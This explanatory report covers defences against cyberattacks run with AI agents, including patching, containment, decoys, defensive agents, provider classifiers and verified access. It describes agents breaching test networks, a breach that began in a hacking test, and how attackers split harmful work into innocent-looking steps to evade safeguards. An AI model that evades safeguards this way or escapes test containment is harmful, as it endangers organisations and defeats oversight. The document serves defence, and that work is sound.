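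Limited permissions reduce what an attacker can reach with a stolen account or token. If a sales manager can't change the company's cloud systems, neither can an attacker who takes over her account. CISA advises the same for machines: equipment facing the internet should be able to reach only the internal resources it needs. In the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, a restriction like this kept agents from setting up hidden access in the cloud systems, but the attacker still got far enough to demand a ransom.

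The drawback of tight permissions is that people have to wait for access. An employee covering for a sick colleague may need access that only the IT manager can grant, and the manager may be on holiday.

Segmentation puts boundaries between parts of a network. If the kitchen company has 50 machines that can all connect to each other, an intruder on one of them can try to break into the other 49. If the machines are split into five groups of ten, the intruder can try only nine until he finds a way across a boundary. The company has to work out which connections it needs, and blocking the wrong one can stop orders from reaching the warehouse.

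Relying on segmentation alone is risky. In AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI's two Astra models took control of the separate research area in every run that finished. But even the faster model typically needed more than 15 hours, which could have given a security team on a real network time to respond.

### Having less to attack

A company can also remove systems from the internet altogether. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes the case for this "defensive minimalism", as Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, calls it. Roth argues that agents make it practical to search even an obscure company's home-made applications, forgotten web addresses and old versions of its website. He therefore wants companies to let outsiders reach only the functions that people need for their jobs.

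Suppose each system exposed to the internet has an independent 2% chance of a serious overlooked flaw. A company with 30 such systems has about a 45% chance of at least one flaw. Taking 20 of them off the internet reduces that to about 18%. The company doesn't have to know which of those 20 had a flaw, and it no longer has to update them to protect against outside attackers.

CISA advises extra protection for systems that have to stay online, such as the page where customers place orders. Removing other systems can be unpopular because people may still use them, for example to log in remotely every weekend.

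### Faster patching

A software update, or patch, protects against attacks on the flaw it fixes only if it is installed before the attacker arrives. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), which argues against trying to fight AI with AI, uses the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between networks in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers without any AI. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw about two months earlier, and updated computers were safe from that method of spreading however fast WannaCry moved. AI agents differ from WannaCry in that an agent that finds one flaw fixed can look for another.

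Organisations still patch slowly. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) cites Verizon data from more than 13,000 organisations, which had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Attackers often need only a day or two to exploit a flaw once someone has published a proof of concept.

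In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to deal with flaws that meet all four. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports deadlines of two weeks or two months for lower-risk flaws. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the order applies only to civilian agencies, but CISA encouraged others to do something similar and linked the order to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the speed of exploitation.

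Deferring some updates makes sense. Suppose, for example, that a break-in would cost the kitchen company $40,000. An immediate update has a 2% chance of breaking a system, which would cost $5,000, so the average cost of updating is $100. Waiting avoids that risk but leaves the flaw open.

| System | Daily chance of a break-in | Average loss from waiting 3 days | Average loss from waiting 43 days |
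|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet, attackers active | 1% | About $1,200 | About $14,000 |
| Internal, no known attacks | 0.001% | About $1 | About $17 |

The company should update the exposed system at once, even at the risk of an outage, and can update the internal one more slowly. Outages can be serious. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Installing an update on a few machines first reduces this risk but takes time.

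Even three days may be too slow for the most dangerous flaws. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised IT teams to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The kitchen company has one IT manager, so it would probably need automatic updates or a supplier to install them.

### Containing an attack automatically

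Zero-days have no patch, so companies also need a way to stop an intruder who has already got in. With automatic isolation, software disconnects a machine or locks an account as soon as the evidence reaches a set threshold. In the earlier example of an attack with six ten-minute stages, an analyst who needed an hour was always too late, but software that acts within a minute could respond in time to any of the first five alerts.

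Defenders often lose time deciding whether to act. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system still takes an hour. CISA therefore advises organisations to choose containment measures in advance, test them, and name the people who may use them. At the kitchen company, the owner could agree before an attack that the IT manager may disconnect the customer database without calling him.

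Whether software should act alone depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. Consider a company whose 40 employees each work 250 days a year, for a total of 10,000 employee-days. If the software raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 of those days, the company gets ten false alarms a year. Suppose it also faces one real attack every five years, which would cost $40,000 if it succeeded, and either response below would stop it.

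| Automatic response | Cost of one false alarm | Yearly cost of false alarms | Average yearly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one account for two hours | $60 | $600 | $8,000 |
| Shut down the ordering system for a day | $5,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 |

Locking the account is clearly worthwhile, even though it locks out 50 employees by mistake for every attack it stops. Automatically shutting down the ordering system would cost far more than it saves. It makes sense to automate steps that are cheap and reversible, and to have a person decide on the expensive ones.

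None of this works unless the software recognises an attack. CISA recommends collecting logs from different systems on a separate platform, where staff can connect related events and an intruder can't easily alter the records. It also suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity, security tools that stop running, and unusual outgoing traffic. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's warning that future agent frameworks may be stealthier than today's noisy ones. Watching for bursts may therefore become less useful, but a locked account would still stop a quiet attacker.

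### Making each attempt cost more

A defender can make an attack less profitable by raising the cost of an attempt or lowering its chance of success. A rate limit raises the cost by restricting how often someone can try. Trying 10,000 passwords takes about 17 minutes at ten guesses a second, but 83 days at five guesses an hour.

Limits on login attempts do little against a stolen password that works on the first try, but a company can also limit what an account does after login. If the sales manager's account can open only 500 customer records an hour, copying 50,000 of them takes 100 hours. An agent can wait that long, but it has to remain undetected for more than four days. The same limit would also delay the manager when she needs the whole list for a Christmas mailing.

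A decoy is a fake password, file or server that no employee has any reason to use. Anyone who touches it is probably an intruder, so a decoy produces few false alarms, though the company's own security scan may set it off.

Decoys may work particularly well against agents because, according to the NCSC, the frameworks search exhaustively. Suppose an intruder finds 50 passwords, five of them fake, and can't tell which. A person who tries three at random has a 28% chance of using at least one fake. An agent that tries ten has a 69% chance, and one that tries all 50 will certainly use one. These numbers are only illustrative, and CISA's alert doesn't mention decoys. Someone or something also has to respond when a decoy is triggered.

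### Advice from the cyber agencies

Government guidance issued in 2026 consists mostly of familiar measures. In June, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States jointly told organisations to assume that breaches will happen, practise their response and concentrate on fast containment (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They also recommended using AI for defence, but said success would come from getting the basics right rather than having the most tools. According to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, the FBI followed in December with Countershift, a six-step approach that also aims to speed up the reporting of intrusions.

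CISA is keeping to familiar advice because, in its view, agent frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. By November, it had responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The NCSC also found that the attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and concluded that good practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

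This conclusion carries some weight because the NCSC helps victims and sells no security products. But the agency can judge only the attacks it knows of, and a preventable weakness can still be hard to prevent in practice. If a company has 100 possible weaknesses and deals with each one correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting all of them right, and an agent that tries them all is likely to find any the company missed.

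Basic measures also don't prevent all harm. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's finding that rapid attempts on organisations' internet-facing systems caused downtime in some cases and break-ins in others. Two weeks earlier, Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned that organisations without strong operational discipline could be overwhelmed, even though the flaws involved were simple and well understood.

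### Defensive agents

Companies can give some of this work to agents of their own. Google has an agent that investigates alerts, gathers evidence and explains its verdict. Ramsey and Chakravarty, who work for Google, report that it has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds.

That is 30 times faster, but if a person still takes an hour to decide what to do, the whole response only falls from 90 minutes to 61. The speed figure also doesn't measure accuracy. If an agent wrongly dismissed 1% of 5 million alerts, that would be 50,000 alerts, some of which might have been real attacks. Ramsey and Chakravarty also claim a 70% reduction in breach risks and costs, but don't explain how Google calculated it.

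In the most informative example, Google had an agent check the company's defences against a recent attack on Axios, a software component that many web applications use. The agent broke the attack down into behaviours, produced artificial logs of each stage and ran Google's existing detection rules on them. The rules detected the middle of the attack but missed the entry and the final connection to the attacker's server. Staff then used the results to write new rules.

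A defender could have stopped this attack partway through, after the initial entry. The exercise is good evidence that an agent can find gaps in a company's defences, but weaker evidence that the new rules would catch a different attack, because the agent already knew what to look for and the logs were artificial.

Agents do worse when nobody knows where to look. In one incident, Wiz's agent never found how the intruder got in. They seem to be better at finding weaknesses in advance, as when AISI's staff used them to check their own research platform. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems as well as to detect threats.

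Google keeps people in control of high-impact actions. Its software combines agents that reason about an alert with fixed procedures for responding to it, so a company can decide beforehand what an agent may do. This is probably wise, because a defensive agent that can lock any account in the company could do a lot of damage by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes the NCSC's concerns about agents that have too much access, behave unpredictably, or act faster than people can review.

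Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with his favourite maxim, from the researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". A defender who accidentally breaks a company's ordering system has to explain it to the system's owner, while an attacker can move on to another company.

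Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* in September that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in attacks. The timing is consistent with Chismon's forecast, but it doesn't show that defensive AI failed, because many victims may not have used it or installed the fixes.

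Britain wants to go further with Cyber Shield, a national system of agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure (The Record, *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*). Computer Weekly reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, and that they may not need a person to do so. Cyber Shield has no published results yet, and Britain would face the same question of which actions agents may take alone.

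### What an AI provider can see

If one agent attacks thirty companies, each company sees only what happens on its own network. The provider of the agent's model can see the instructions, plan and tool results for all thirty, so it may recognise the attack before the first victim does. It can still miss steps that the attacker carries out by hand or with another company's model.

A provider can ban accounts based on the activity it sees, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts in its study. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its September 2026 report and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. But bans can come too late for the first victims. In one case, attackers kept using a victim's AI access for weeks.

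Classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a request or response looks like misuse, can act sooner. Guru and colleagues report that real-time safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models now block requests for prohibited activities, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The company also uses probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, and is developing ways to detect patterns that span many steps, such as an agent choosing where to go next in a network.

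Signals that span many steps matter because a single request may look harmless. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) criticises safeguards that assume harmful intent will appear in individual requests or responses. Scanning a server, reading its settings and testing a password are all routine IT work, and only their sequence and the lack of the owner's consent distinguish an attack.

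Even an accurate classifier will stop many innocent users if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 malicious sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged session in twelve would be an attack. A provider that blocked every flagged session would get in the way of the security staff it wants to help.

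Anthropic hasn't published error rates for its classifiers in these reports. Its main published result is that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. All the cyber cases in its September report involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have lacked access to the stronger models, found the others good enough, or gone undetected. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models with their safeguards disabled, so those tests don't show how well OpenAI's safeguards work either.

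### Verified access and delayed release

Because attackers and security professionals make similar requests, providers also try to check who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue with higher-risk work that the safeguards might otherwise block. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly ties wider access to an identity check. An approved penetration tester at the kitchen company could use a model to test the old server without a refusal at every step.

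Knowing who a user is does not reliably show what they intend. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, he had a record as a useful security researcher with his own victims. A verified account would also be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and the provider would see the thief's requests under the real owner's name.

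Guru and colleagues don't report how many defenders the programme has approved, how many attackers it has turned away or how much useful work it has made possible, so the case for its value still rests mostly on argument. A small company may gain little from the programme directly, because it has no security specialist for the programme to verify.

Delaying a strong model's release gives defenders time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available, so it can design safeguards. The company also gave only selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which let some defenders look for flaws before most attackers could use a model that strong.

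The head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's company network range three months after Mythos Preview did, though less often. That gap is about twice the median time organisations take to fix a known exploited flaw. It could help a typical organisation considerably, but half of organisations take longer than the median, and none can install a fix until someone has found the flaw and written a patch.

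### Models with no provider watching

Once people can download a model, its developer can't see how they use it, ban them or update the copies they already have. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that access controls fail once models are widely available. The NCSC reports that attackers combine agent frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Using a reseller leaves a trail with some provider, which an attacker can avoid by running a model on his own computer.

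Withdrawing the frameworks doesn't help much either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that people had copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times by the time its developer closed the source code on 8 October. ARTEX accounted for about 46% of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure that the centre identified worldwide, CyberStrikeAI for 28% and PentAGI for 14%. Defenders who can detect these three would catch most of what the centre found, until modified versions become common. The centre also warns Canadian organisations when it learns that someone is targeting them, which works whichever model the attacker uses.

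Provider safeguards can still limit attackers while open models remain weaker. Kimi K3 usually made much less progress on AISI's company network range than the best American models. An attacker limited to the weaker model will probably fail more often and need more attempts, which cost money and give defenders more to notice. The benefit shrinks as open models improve, and it is already small for a company with a neglected server, which a weaker model may be able to breach.

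More radically, Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build agents that are good at attacking, so that defenders can predict how attacks will happen and fix the weaknesses first. Red teams have long attacked systems for the same reason. The agents would work only in closely monitored test networks, and researchers would use the findings to train separate agents that can only defend.

The proposal depends on keeping the attacking agents contained. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of hacking abilities, so a test network won't necessarily contain them. A leaked attacking agent would also add to the models that nobody can recall. But refusing to build such agents wouldn't remove the open models and frameworks that criminals already have. The kitchen company could benefit from the research without running an attacking agent itself, if somebody turns the findings into updates it can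 install.
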